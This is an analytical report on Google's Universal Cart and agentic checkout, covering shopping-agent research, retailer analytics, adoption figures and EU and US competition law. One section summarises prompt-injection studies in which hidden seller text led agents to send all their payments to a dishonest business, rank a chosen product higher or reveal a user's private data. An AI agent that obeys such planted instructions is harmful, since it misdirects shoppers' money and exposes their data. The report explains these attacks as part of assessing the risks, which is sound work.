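*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents based on several companies' AI models bought products from a mock online shop. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, reviews and labels and kept everything else about them the same, so they could measure how much each change affected the agents' choices.

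A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the models chose it. All the models favoured the top row, but they differed over which column they preferred. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour those the shop endorsed. Like people, they also preferred lower prices and better ratings, but the strength of these preferences varied widely between models.

The researchers then let another AI agent rewrite product descriptions for a seller. Small changes in wording sometimes increased the seller's share of sales substantially. If two retailers sold equally good running shoes for $105, the buying agent might choose the pair whose description was better written for an AI reader.

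*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when sellers use agents too. In its simulated market of 100 customers and 300 businesses, the customers' agents looked for restaurants and home improvement services. The agents could search, exchange messages, compare proposals and pay.

The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search results were very good, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model was also too quick to accept the first proposal it received. As a result, responding fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. This would defeat much of the purpose of a shopping agent, which is supposed to compare offers that a person wouldn't have the patience to check.

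It is hard to know how far these results apply to Google's agent. The experiments used models from 2025, and Tasks runs on the much newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The researchers also varied the order in which the models received products, while Google controls that order in its own systems. Someone could repeat the first experiment with Tasks by giving it the same request many times and changing only the order of the products.

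### Can a seller mislead the agent?

Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and some of it may contain instructions meant for them. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. Google warns in *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, a help page for a different Gemini feature, that these instructions could trick an agent into placing an order without confirmation or changing a delivery address.

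Bansal and colleagues tried several kinds of manipulation in their simulated market, including fake credentials and hidden instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them, but hidden instructions led OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and Zhu, 2026) tested AP2 more directly, by attacking a shopping agent the researchers had built on the protocol with Google's agent-building software and its Gemini 2.5 Flash model. One attack made the agent rank a chosen product higher, and another got it to reveal a user's private data. Both worked with fairly simple text. Neither required forging a signature, because they influenced the model before it reached the payment stage. If a similar attack had moved an inferior pair of shoes to the top of the agent's list, the retailer would still have signed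 a real order and the shopper's mandates would still have been valid.

The researchers tested an agent they had built themselves, so the test doesn't show that the same attacks would work on Tasks. Google has added protections to its own agent, including filters for prompt injection and its Safe Browsing service, which limits the links Gemini can open. Each account also gets its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software. This helps keep users' data separate but, as Owen noted, doesn't stop the agent from acting on real websites.

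Asking the shopper to confirm would catch some of these problems. Someone who reads the order before approving it may notice a strange delivery address or the wrong size. They are much less likely to notice that the agent passed over a better pair for $90, because that pair isn't on the screen. Confirmation also becomes less effective the more often an agent asks for it, because people get used to tapping "yes".

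### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

When Google announced its plans in May, heise's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) noted that liability for autonomous purchases was legally unclear. If an agent buys the wrong shoes, the retailer can fairly say it delivered what the order specified. The shopper can say they never wanted those shoes, and the agent's provider can point to its warnings about mistakes. Returning the shoes solves the problem if the retailer accepts them, but someone may still have to pay the postage.

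According to Steele, people who buy through Tasks keep their card's usual protections. These mostly cover fraud and goods that arrive damaged or not at all, so they may not apply when the shopper authorised the agent and the agent chose badly.

In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises to protect eligible customers from charges that result from an AI agent's error. The customer must have authorised an agent registered with American Express, and the agent must have sent the company an authenticated record of what the customer wanted to buy. The company described the protection as a future service and had not yet published its list of registered agents.

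Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that the user had authorized the agent. Luitel objects that the bill does not expressly require anyone to link the agent's records with those of the retailer and the payment service.

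## What retailers can measure and how much the cart is used

Universal Cart lets shoppers buy from a retailer in fewer steps, but they may never visit the retailer's own site. Retailers use site visits to suggest other products, collect email addresses and learn what people look at before they buy. There appear to be no public figures on whether retailers gain or lose overall, though results from other AI shopping services give some indication.

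### What a lost visit costs

Suppose a kitchen shop sells a $90 kettle. Of 1,000 people who open the kettle's page on the shop's site, 30 buy it, and they spend an average of $120 because some add a teapot or a water filter. The shop takes in $3,600. If the same 1,000 people used Google's checkout instead, its convenience might lead 40 of them to buy, but each might buy only the kettle. The shop would again take in $3,600 (40 × $90), so Google's checkout would need to bring in a third more buyers to match the revenue from the shop's own site.

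Cart transfer avoids most of this loss because the shopper still completes the purchase on the retailer's site. It suits retailers that sell many extras, while native checkout works better for products that people usually buy without extras.

Over time, a shop may have to keep paying for ads to reach customers who always start on Google, whereas it pays nothing to bring back those who get used to going straight to its site. In Digiday's *Google’s latest commerce moves deepen the battle over agentic shopping*, published a week after the May announcement, Alicia Gehring of the agency WHITE64 raised this concern about smaller brands, which rely on Google to bring them shoppers at a reasonable price.

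A retailer can remove UCP in Merchant Center and turn it back on later, but Google warns that removal also stops the retailer from showing products in Google's "agentic shopping experiences".

### What the shop sees of three shoppers

Ruth, Tom and Wen each save the same kettle in Universal Cart. Ruth never goes back to it. Two weeks later, Tom moves it to the shop's site and pays there, while Wen buys it on Google.

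| What the shop receives | Ruth saves and leaves | Tom transfers the cart | Wen buys on Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the shopper saves the kettle | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| When the shopper returns | Nothing | Product ID and quantity, then a visit | Product ID, quantity and partial address |
| Name and email address | Never | When Tom signs in or enters them | When Wen clicks "Pay with GPay" |
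| Browsing on its own site | None | Everything from the cart page onwards | None |

Google keeps saved products on its own systems until they are transferred to the retailer, so until then the retailer cannot see who has saved a product or how many people have. Knowing the number would help it decide how much stock to order for Christmas.

The shop learns more about Tom. Google's request includes the address of its UCP profile, so the shop can record where the cart came from. The shop also writes the link that opens the cart, and could add a label so its web analytics software counts these visits separately. But Google's sample request doesn't include the search that led Tom to the kettle or the date he saved it.

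After Wen's purchase, the shop still doesn't know what else she compared the kettle with, or whether a price alert brought her back.

### Reminders and ads for people who leave

Online shops often email customers who fill a cart and leave without buying. The kitchen shop cannot email Ruth, and could not have emailed Wen if she had left Google's checkout without paying. It can send Tom a reminder only if he has signed in or entered his email address.

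Google sends price and restock alerts instead. The shop can trigger a price alert by cutting the kettle's price, but then every buyer gets the discount. Suppose a $10 discount would persuade 20 shoppers to buy, and another 100 would buy at full price anyway. Emailing a code to the 20 would cost the shop $200 in discounts, while cutting the price for everyone would cost $1,200. Direct Offers can limit a discount to fewer people, but Google's AI chooses them.

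The cart has a similar effect on retargeting, which means showing ads to people who have already visited a site. When someone looks at a kettle on the shop's site, software there can mark their browser, and ads for the kettle may then appear on other sites they visit. If Ruth saves the kettle from a Google results page, that software doesn't run. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) argued on launch day that carts abandoned in Google's system would change both retargeting and where the data is held.

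Google could let shops advertise to people who have saved their products. The kitchen shop could then reach Ruth, but it would have to pay Google for an audience it can currently build from its own visitors.

### Which ad gets the credit for a sale?

Retailers need to know which ads lead to sales because much of their income depends on ads. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) attributes 31.5% of US online revenue on Cyber Monday, about $4.9 billion, to paid search.

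Normally, a click on an ad opens the shop's site and passes along a code that identifies the click. If the person buys, software on the confirmation page reports the sale, and the advertising system matches it to the code. Universal Cart can disrupt this tracking in two ways. If Tom clicks an ad, saves the kettle and arrives two weeks later through the link in his cart, the shop's software may credit the cart instead of the ad. Wen never opens the shop's confirmation page, so the software there reports no sale.

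Google itself could match Wen's purchase to an ad, because it knows which ads she clicked and receives her order number, but it has not explained whether it does. Rijo noted on 1 November that Google had not documented how it counts a sale that begins with an ad click and ends on Google's own page. Google's guide to the UCP section of Merchant Center doesn't cover this either.

Miscounting sales could lead shops to spend their money badly. Suppose the kitchen shop pays $1,000 for ads that lead to 50 kettle sales worth $4,500, or $4.50 for each dollar of advertising. If ten of those sales happen on Google's pages and nobody counts them, the figure falls to $3.60, and the shop may cancel ads that work. Sales could also be counted twice. Google's report might credit all 50 sales to ads while the shop's software lists ten of them as unpaid traffic from Google. A manager who added the two reports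 together would count 60 sales instead of 50.

A retailer can check the number of sales, because its own server accepts every order, but it can't check what caused them. Google has an interest in how those sales are explained, since it sells the ads.

An experiment would avoid this problem. The shop could run its ads in some cities, pause them in similar ones and count all the kettles it delivers to each group, wherever the buyers paid. If it sold 500 in the cities with ads and 440 in the others, the ads probably produced about 60 sales. This method needs many orders for a clear result, so it works better for Target than for a small shop.

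### Buying from a YouTube ad

In May, Google said people would soon be able to buy "on the spot" from Shopping ads on YouTube. The brand must have set up UCP and must run the ads in a Demand Gen campaign with its product feed attached. Demand Gen is a type of Google campaign that runs on YouTube and some other Google services. Google does not seem to have announced that this is live, so it may still be only a plan.

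If a shopper buys a kettle directly from a YouTube ad, it's easy to see which ad led to the sale. It's harder if she sees the ad on her television, searches for the kettle on her phone the next day and saves it in Universal Cart. Google might connect these events through her account, but the retailer would have no way to check the connection.

### What Merchant Center adds

The UCP section of Merchant Center has an Analytics tab. Google's guide says the tab shows the retailer's "UCP checkout funnel", meaning how many shoppers reach each stage of a purchase. It also shows key performance metrics, which the guide does not list. For the kitchen shop, the funnel might show that 500 people opened a checkout, 300 reviewed the order and 240 paid. The shop would then look for what put off the 200 who left before the review, such as a high delivery charge.

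A capable technical team could produce much of this itself from the checkout requests the shop's server receives. The tab would be more useful if it showed what happens before the first request, such as how many people saved the kettle. Google's guide does not mention saved carts. It is unclear how much the tab offers a retailer that supports only cart transfer.

In May, Google announced another tool, AI performance insights, which compares a brand's prominence in Google's AI services with that of similar brands. The kitchen shop could use it to learn that Gemini mentions a rival's kettle twice as often as its own, but not how many kettles either business sold as a result.

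### No usage figure for Universal Cart

When Rijo wrote on 1 November, Google had not published any figures on how much people used the cart. Neither Google, its parent company Alphabet nor any retailer appears to have published any since.

Google had good opportunities to provide one. It recommended the cart to holiday shoppers on 16 November (Shaheen, 2026, *How to find the best Black Friday deals and shop smarter*). Two weeks later, *What this year's Black Friday trends say about how people shop* (Rose, 2026) discussed the season's results, focusing mainly on how people used AI to research products, compare them and find gifts.

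*Google shares insights into 2026 Black Friday trends* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Google figures showing that prompts such as "is this a good deal?" rose 190% in a year, and prompts with a maximum price in dollars rose 98%. These increases suggest that shoppers would find price tracking useful, but they do not show how many people used Universal Cart for it. They are also hard to interpret without the number of prompts at the start of the year.

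A shortage of participating shops may also limit use of the cart. PPC Land reported that Originality.ai, a company that detects AI-written text, scanned more than 3 million websites in May and found a UCP file on only 26. The scan probably missed some working connections, since none of the 26 sites belonged to the companies that developed UCP, and Target and Walmart were already selling through UCP. It also took place five months before the cart launched. Still, the low count suggests that few independent shops had adopted UCP without Google's help.

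### Researching, clicking and paying

Reports on the 2026 holiday season differ widely on AI shopping, largely because they measure different activities. A person can ask an AI assistant which kettle to buy, click a link from the assistant to a shop, or complete the purchase without visiting the shop.

More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI for research, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). A smaller share, one in five, started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026).

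Adobe found that clicks from AI services to shops rose 91% from the previous Cyber Monday. It also found that visitors from AI services were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% a year earlier.

Adobe also found that visits from AI services each brought in 103% more revenue. Most of that came from a 72% higher chance of buying, and the rest implies that the average order was about 18% larger (2.03 ÷ 1.72 = 1.18). This is good news for cart transfer, which also sends people to a shop after they have done their research. But Adobe did not assign shoppers to AI at random, so people who click through from an assistant may already have decided what they want, and many would have bought it anyway.

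Purchases by AI agents are still rare. Manic put them at about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cited a New York Times report that Stripe had recorded $20 million in agents' orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That is about $1 for every $2,000 of the $40 billion in payments Stripe handled over the same period a year earlier. The $40 billion includes many payments unrelated to holiday shopping, but agents' share would still be tiny in a fairer comparison.

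| Activity | Evidence from the 2026 season | Would it include Universal Cart? |
|---|---|---|
| Researching with AI | Over half of Black Friday shoppers (Manic) | Possibly, if people found the product in AI Mode or Gemini |
| Clicking from AI to a shop | Up 91% on Cyber Monday (Adobe) | Possibly, for cart transfers |
| Having an agent place the order | About one order in 6,150 (Manic) | Probably not, unless the count treats every UCP purchase as an agent's |

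Wen paid inside Google, but she chose the kettle and clicked the button herself, so the last row doesn't quite describe her purchase. Most published figures do not separate purchases that people decide on themselves and pay for inside an AI service from purchases that an agent decides on.

Growth rates can make a small market look large. Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* that nobody had put a dollar value on the agents' sales. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* a fourfold monthly rise in visits by shopping agents to shops that use commercetools' software. One agent may check 50 shops and buy from none, so visits can rise much faster than sales.

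People also seem more willing to take AI's advice than to let it pay. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. That reluctance should matter less for Universal Cart, where the shopper approves every payment. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle, since a saved cart contains shopping data. Digiday cited research by the marketing company Quad and The Harris Poll in which 73% of Americans felt uneasy about how AI might use their shopping data.

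### The closest thing to a figure for Google

Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, counts the orders that AI agents place with the shops in its network. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) breaks them down by company. (BFCM stands for Black Friday and Cyber Monday.)

| Agent | Share of agents' orders, 23–29 November | Average order, September to November | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|---|
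| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Shop's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT | 18% | $238 | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2% | $235 | Shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | UCP |

Forter says it counts only orders that an agent placed, but the Google row may include purchases like Wen's. Google's agent, Tasks, was still using retailers' websites in November, so orders that arrived through UCP most likely came from native checkout. The average order of $116 fits this explanation, because it is much closer to the $98 people spent on direct purchases than to the $237 average for all agents.

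If that is right, Google's 2% includes purchases from Universal Cart and from "Buy now" buttons elsewhere on Google, but leaves out shoppers like Tom, who pay on the shop's site. The figure is weak evidence that few people bought through the cart over the holiday, because Forter's network might include few of the retailers that offer native checkout. Shops without native checkout can't receive these orders, however popular the cart is.

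Forter's data also shows that orders through UCP and the rival protocol grew even as their share of agents' orders fell. That share dropped from 85% in the week of 7 September to 20% in the week of 23 November, after Meta launched Muse. Agents' total orders grew sixteenfold over roughly the same period, so orders through the two protocols rose about fourfold.

Forter recorded 197 times as many orders from AI agents during Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season, but they were still a tiny part of the market by Stripe's and Manic's figures. Brian Stempeck, a co-founder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing". Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, replied in effect that it was too soon to judge a three-month-old technology, and said that people who tried it seemed to be coming back.

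### What happened to rival checkouts

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, more than a year before Universal Cart. It let people buy from shops without leaving ChatGPT, and was released alongside the Agentic Commerce Protocol. By late May 2026, Digiday was calling Instant Checkout "now defunct". Forter still recorded ChatGPT orders through the protocol in November, so OpenAI had dropped Instant Checkout but was still pursuing sales through ChatGPT.

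The most useful result comes from Walmart, which reported that Instant Checkout converted "three times worse" than links from ChatGPT to its own site, according to PPC Land. If 30 of every 1,000 people who followed a link bought something, about ten of every 1,000 would have bought in the chat.

This fits with Adobe's finding that shoppers who leave an AI service for a shop's own site buy fairly often, since Walmart shoppers who could pay without leaving bought much less. But PPC Land does not report whether the two groups saw the same products or how large each group was. People may have followed links for expensive or unfamiliar products and used the chat for small purchases, or the other way round. Without a random split, some of the difference may come from the shoppers and products rather than the checkout.

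Microsoft launched Copilot Checkout on 8 January 2026 with PayPal, Shopify and Stripe. It would be a helpful comparison because Microsoft, like Google, has both a search engine and an AI assistant, but no conversion figures for it seem to be public.

Amazon's assistant works inside Amazon's own shop. In May 2026, the company replaced its earlier chatbot, Rufus, with Alexa for Shopping, which can answer questions in the main search bar and look for deals automatically. Omni Talk (2025), a retail industry blog, repeated a claim that users of Amazon's chatbot were 60% more likely to buy. Someone who asks whether a kettle will work in a caravan is probably close to buying one, so the difference cannot all be attributed to the chatbot. Amazon's shoppers also pay through the same checkout whether or not they use the assistant, so the result is little evidence of how they would respond to paying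 outside the shop.

### Will Google do better than OpenAI?

Native checkout has the same basic weakness as Instant Checkout, because buyers pay away from the shop's site. Those who want to compare kettles there, or use loyalty points, have a reason to leave the checkout. Walmart's experience suggests that removing steps from the purchase is not enough to overcome this.

Google has some advantages. Many shoppers already have a card and address saved with Google, and its buttons appear in ordinary search results, where people are used to looking for products. Universal Cart also keeps a product until the price falls, which can bring back someone who was not ready to buy. A commerce executive who spoke anonymously to Digiday thought Google had a better chance than OpenAI for now, given what had happened to Instant Checkout.

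Cart transfer could let Universal Cart become popular even if native checkout did badly. Shoppers who prefer to pay on the retailer's own site, at Walmart or elsewhere, can still use the cart to collect products and track prices before leaving to buy them. Google would know less about those sales, though.

A large retailer could measure how many sales native checkout adds, because it chooses which products are eligible. It could take 200 products that do not compete with one another, turn on native checkout for a random half, and compare the two halves' total sales across Google and its own site. Suppose the eligible half sold 1,050 units, 300 of them through Google's checkout, and the other half sold 1,000. Native checkout would have added about 50 sales, but a report that counted only purchases through Google's checkout would show 300.

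## Competition law and the countries where the cart is offered

Google has launched Universal Cart only in the United States. It has named Canada, Australia and the UK as the next countries for its checkout, but not the European Union, where regulators fined it in July 2026 for favouring its own services in search results.

### What self-preferencing means

Self-preferencing is when a company that runs a dominant service gives its own products better placement there than its rivals' products. Suppose someone searches for a kettle, and Google shows its own price comparison box, with pictures and filters, above a plain link to an independent comparison site. The independent site may be just as good, but more people will use Google's box because they see it first.

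The European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion under EU competition law in 2017 over how it displayed and ranked shopping results. Google fought the case in court for years and paid $3.0 billion in 2024, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a legal note in Alphabet's accounts.

The EU has since passed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for a few very large platforms, known as gatekeepers. Article 6(5) forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. Google has had to follow that rule in its search engine since 7 March 2024.

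### The July 2026 decision

On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million for two breaches of the DMA (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Of this, €460 million was for self-preferencing in shopping, hotel, transport and sports results. The other €430 million was for restricting how app developers on Google Play could direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, which has no bearing on Universal Cart.

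The self-preferencing fine was about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission also gave Google 60 days to comply, and the penalties for missing that deadline could be much larger. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services in EU search* reports that they can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. On Alphabet's 2025 turnover of €356.51 billion, that would be about €49 million a day. The Commission would have to make a further decision before imposing these penalties.

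To decide whether Google had broken Article 6(5), the Commission used a three-part test:

1. Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine and shows it in or beside the search results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results.
3. Google treats its own service more favourably.

The Commission interpreted each part broadly. It counts a group of results as a distinct service if people can use it to filter and compare offers on the results page with a view to buying. Another company's service is similar if it performs the same kind of task, even if shoppers would not substitute one for the other. Favourable treatment includes showing a service more often, with more information or pictures, or with more to click on.

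The European Commission's decision in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that nine Google services failed the test, including comparison shopping, flights, hotels and Google Maps. Google's free product listings, for instance, open a preview page with prices, stock, ratings, delivery costs and return policies. They also have their own tab at the top of the page, which no individual rival has.

Unlike in an ordinary competition case, the Commission did not have to prove that any of this had harmed shoppers or competitors.

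### How Google responded

Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence as its own, or by removing the extra prominence it gives its own. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the required changes "product degradation driven by a small group of self-serving complainants", according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026).

Google introduced a new layout in Europe on 8 September. Reuters reported that one specialised search engine would appear at the top of the page, followed by two others with fewer details. A carousel below them would show businesses such as hotels, airlines and restaurants, without live prices.

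An unnamed Google official called this the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's 29-year history. The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud* (2026) pointed out that nobody outside Google can check such claims. Google also said that earlier DMA changes had cut free direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%, but did not publish the data. Still, Google's underlying objection is reasonable. If a booking site takes the best place on the page, a small hotel may have to pay commission on a guest who was already looking for it.

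The deadline passed on 21 September, and the Commission does not appear to have said whether the new layout complies. In July it called some of Google's proposals "substantial progress", which falls short of approval.

It is also unclear whether Google has appealed against the fines. PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026) reported in July that the company was considering an appeal. Companies normally have two months and ten days to appeal, so the deadline probably passed in early October, but there seem to be no reports of a filing. Google did appeal against two separate DMA orders, which Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* says require it to open Android to other companies' AI software and to give rival search engines access to search data.

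### Would the EU rule cover Universal Cart?

The July decision predates the cart's launch and does not cover it. If Google brought the American version to Europe, the part most exposed to competition law would be the panel in ordinary search results, where "Add to cart" and "Buy now" sit beneath a larger link to the retailer.

The case for concern is that Google controls this page and uses it to promote its own cart and payment service. The cart would probably count as a distinct service because shoppers can use it to collect offers from competing shops and start a purchase. The Commission has already objected to similar buttons in Google's local results, where buttons for directions and table reservations open Google Maps, while competing services have no comparable link to their own maps.

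Google is not the seller, but saying so probably would not help it much, because comparison sites and hotel booking services often aren't the seller either, and Google's versions of both broke the rule.

The size of the retailer's link is a better defence against the charge that Google keeps shoppers away from retailers than against a complaint under Article 6(5), which is about how Google treats similar services. A shop's own website is not very similar to a cart for many shops. A comparison site where people can save products and get price alerts would be a closer match, but such a site has no button in the panel.

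UCP's openness has the same limitation. Any company can use the protocol to build a rival cart, and several of Google's competitors help govern it, but neither gives a rival a button in Google's search results. Google could offer rivals a place on the condition that they become its partners. In July, the Commission ruled out this kind of arrangement unless Google can justify the condition, because it turns competitors into suppliers to Google's own service.

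Google's best argument may be that no service is comparable to the cart. Few services let people save products from many retailers and then pay for them, and the Commission would have to identify some that already appear in search results. Comparison sites with saved lists are plausible candidates, since the Commission looks at what a service does, without requiring an exact match.

The rule might also cover only some of the places where the cart appears. The Commission has not decided how the rule applies to AI Mode and is still discussing Google's proposals. The Gemini app is not among the eight Google services that the Commission designated in 2023. Google might therefore face less legal risk if it offered the cart to Europeans only in the Gemini app.

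Google Pay raises a separate issue under Article 5(7) of the DMA, which bars gatekeepers from requiring businesses to use their payment services. Retailers that want native checkout must accept Google Pay, although Google could reply that they can choose cart transfer instead.

### Facts that would decide the argument

A self-preferencing case against Google would depend mainly on whether a rival cart could get an equivalent button in the panel without becoming a supplier to Google. If it could, the case would lose most of its basis.

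A retailer could also test whether Google ranks products higher when shoppers can buy them through Google's checkout. It could make a random half of its products eligible for native checkout and record where each half appears in the results. If the eligible products consistently appeared higher, Google would be using its ranking to promote its checkout, which would be a more serious competition concern than adding a checkout button.

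Google also knows how often people click each button. Retailers would gain if "Add to cart" mostly attracted people who would otherwise have left without buying, but rivals would have a stronger complaint if it mostly attracted people who would have used a comparison site. An American court would probably need this evidence, but the Commission would not.

### What US law requires

A group of US states made a similar argument about self-preferencing, claiming that Google had illegally limited the visibility of specialised search services such as Expedia and Yelp. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed that claim in August 2023, before the trial, because the states had not shown that the practice harmed competition in the markets at issue.

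Mehta ruled a year later that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. That ruling concerned Google's contracts with companies such as Apple to be the default search engine on their devices. The remedies he ordered in September 2025 therefore deal mainly with contracts and data, and two of them could affect the cart indirectly.

Google is not allowed to make exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It cannot, for example, pay a phone maker to carry Gemini and no other assistant, so the phone could still carry a competitor's assistant with its own shopping cart. Google must also give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data about how people use search. This might help them build better product search, but it would not give them access to saved carts.

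The remedies do not stop Google from placing its own cart in its search results. Both sides appealed in early 2026, so the terms may change.

The American and European cases both began years before Google announced the cart. An authority could be examining the cart separately, since regulators often keep early inquiries confidential.

### Where Google plans to go next

In May, Google said it would bring UCP checkout to Canada and Australia "in the coming months" and to the UK later. Google has not given a date for Universal Cart itself in any of these countries.

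| | Checkout on Google | UCP setup in Merchant Center | Universal Cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Available | Rolling out gradually | Rolling out since 15 October 2026 |
| Canada and Australia | "In the coming months", as of May 2026 | Early 2027 | No date |
| United Kingdom | After Canada and Australia | Not mentioned | No date |
| European Union | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

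The 2027 date comes from a Merchant Center guide, in which Google says the setup pages will reach Australia and Canada "early next year". Google could connect a few large retailers there sooner, but most shops will probably have to wait for those pages.

Google also plans to extend UCP to hotel booking and local food delivery. Adding hotels would be sensitive in Europe because Google's hotel search is one of the nine services in the July decision.

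### Does regulation explain the EU's absence?

On launch day, Constantin wrote that Europe's absence was "not an oversight" and pointed to the July fine. Google does not seem to have given a reason.

The dates weaken this explanation a little. Google published its list of countries in May, two months before the fine, so the fine cannot have influenced the list. The investigation could have, since the Commission had told Google in March 2025 that the company appeared to be breaking the rule.

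The UK is a useful comparison because it also regulates Google's search service. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status", which lets the CMA set rules for how Google treats other businesses. The CMA then proposed several, including one on fair ranking. In March 2026, Google wrote, "We don't give our own products special treatment", in *Google's response to the CMA's consultation on potential requirements for Search*. Two months later, it put the UK on its list of countries for the cart.

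The prospect of regulation was therefore not enough to keep a country off the list. But the British rules were still proposals in March, while the EU's had been in force for two years and Google was under investigation for breaking them. The UK also comes last on the list. The UK's inclusion is only moderate evidence that something other than regulation kept the EU off.

Language could be another reason. The United States and the three countries on the list are all mainly English-speaking, while the EU has 24 official languages. Google could have started with Ireland, where most people speak English, but that is a small market to open on its own.

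Regulation is probably one reason the cart is not yet available in the EU. Google has been removing live prices from parts of its European results to comply with the Digital Markets Act, so this would be an awkward time to add a cart that tracks prices and takes payments. People in the EU also had to wait for Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, which opened in the United States and the UK in March 2023 but not in the EU until July.

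Switzerland would be a good test of whether language or regulation explains a later launch in the EU, because it is outside the EU but most people there speak German, French or Italian. If Google launched the cart there well before it did in Germany, France or Italy, language could not explain the delay, and regulation would be the more likely reason.
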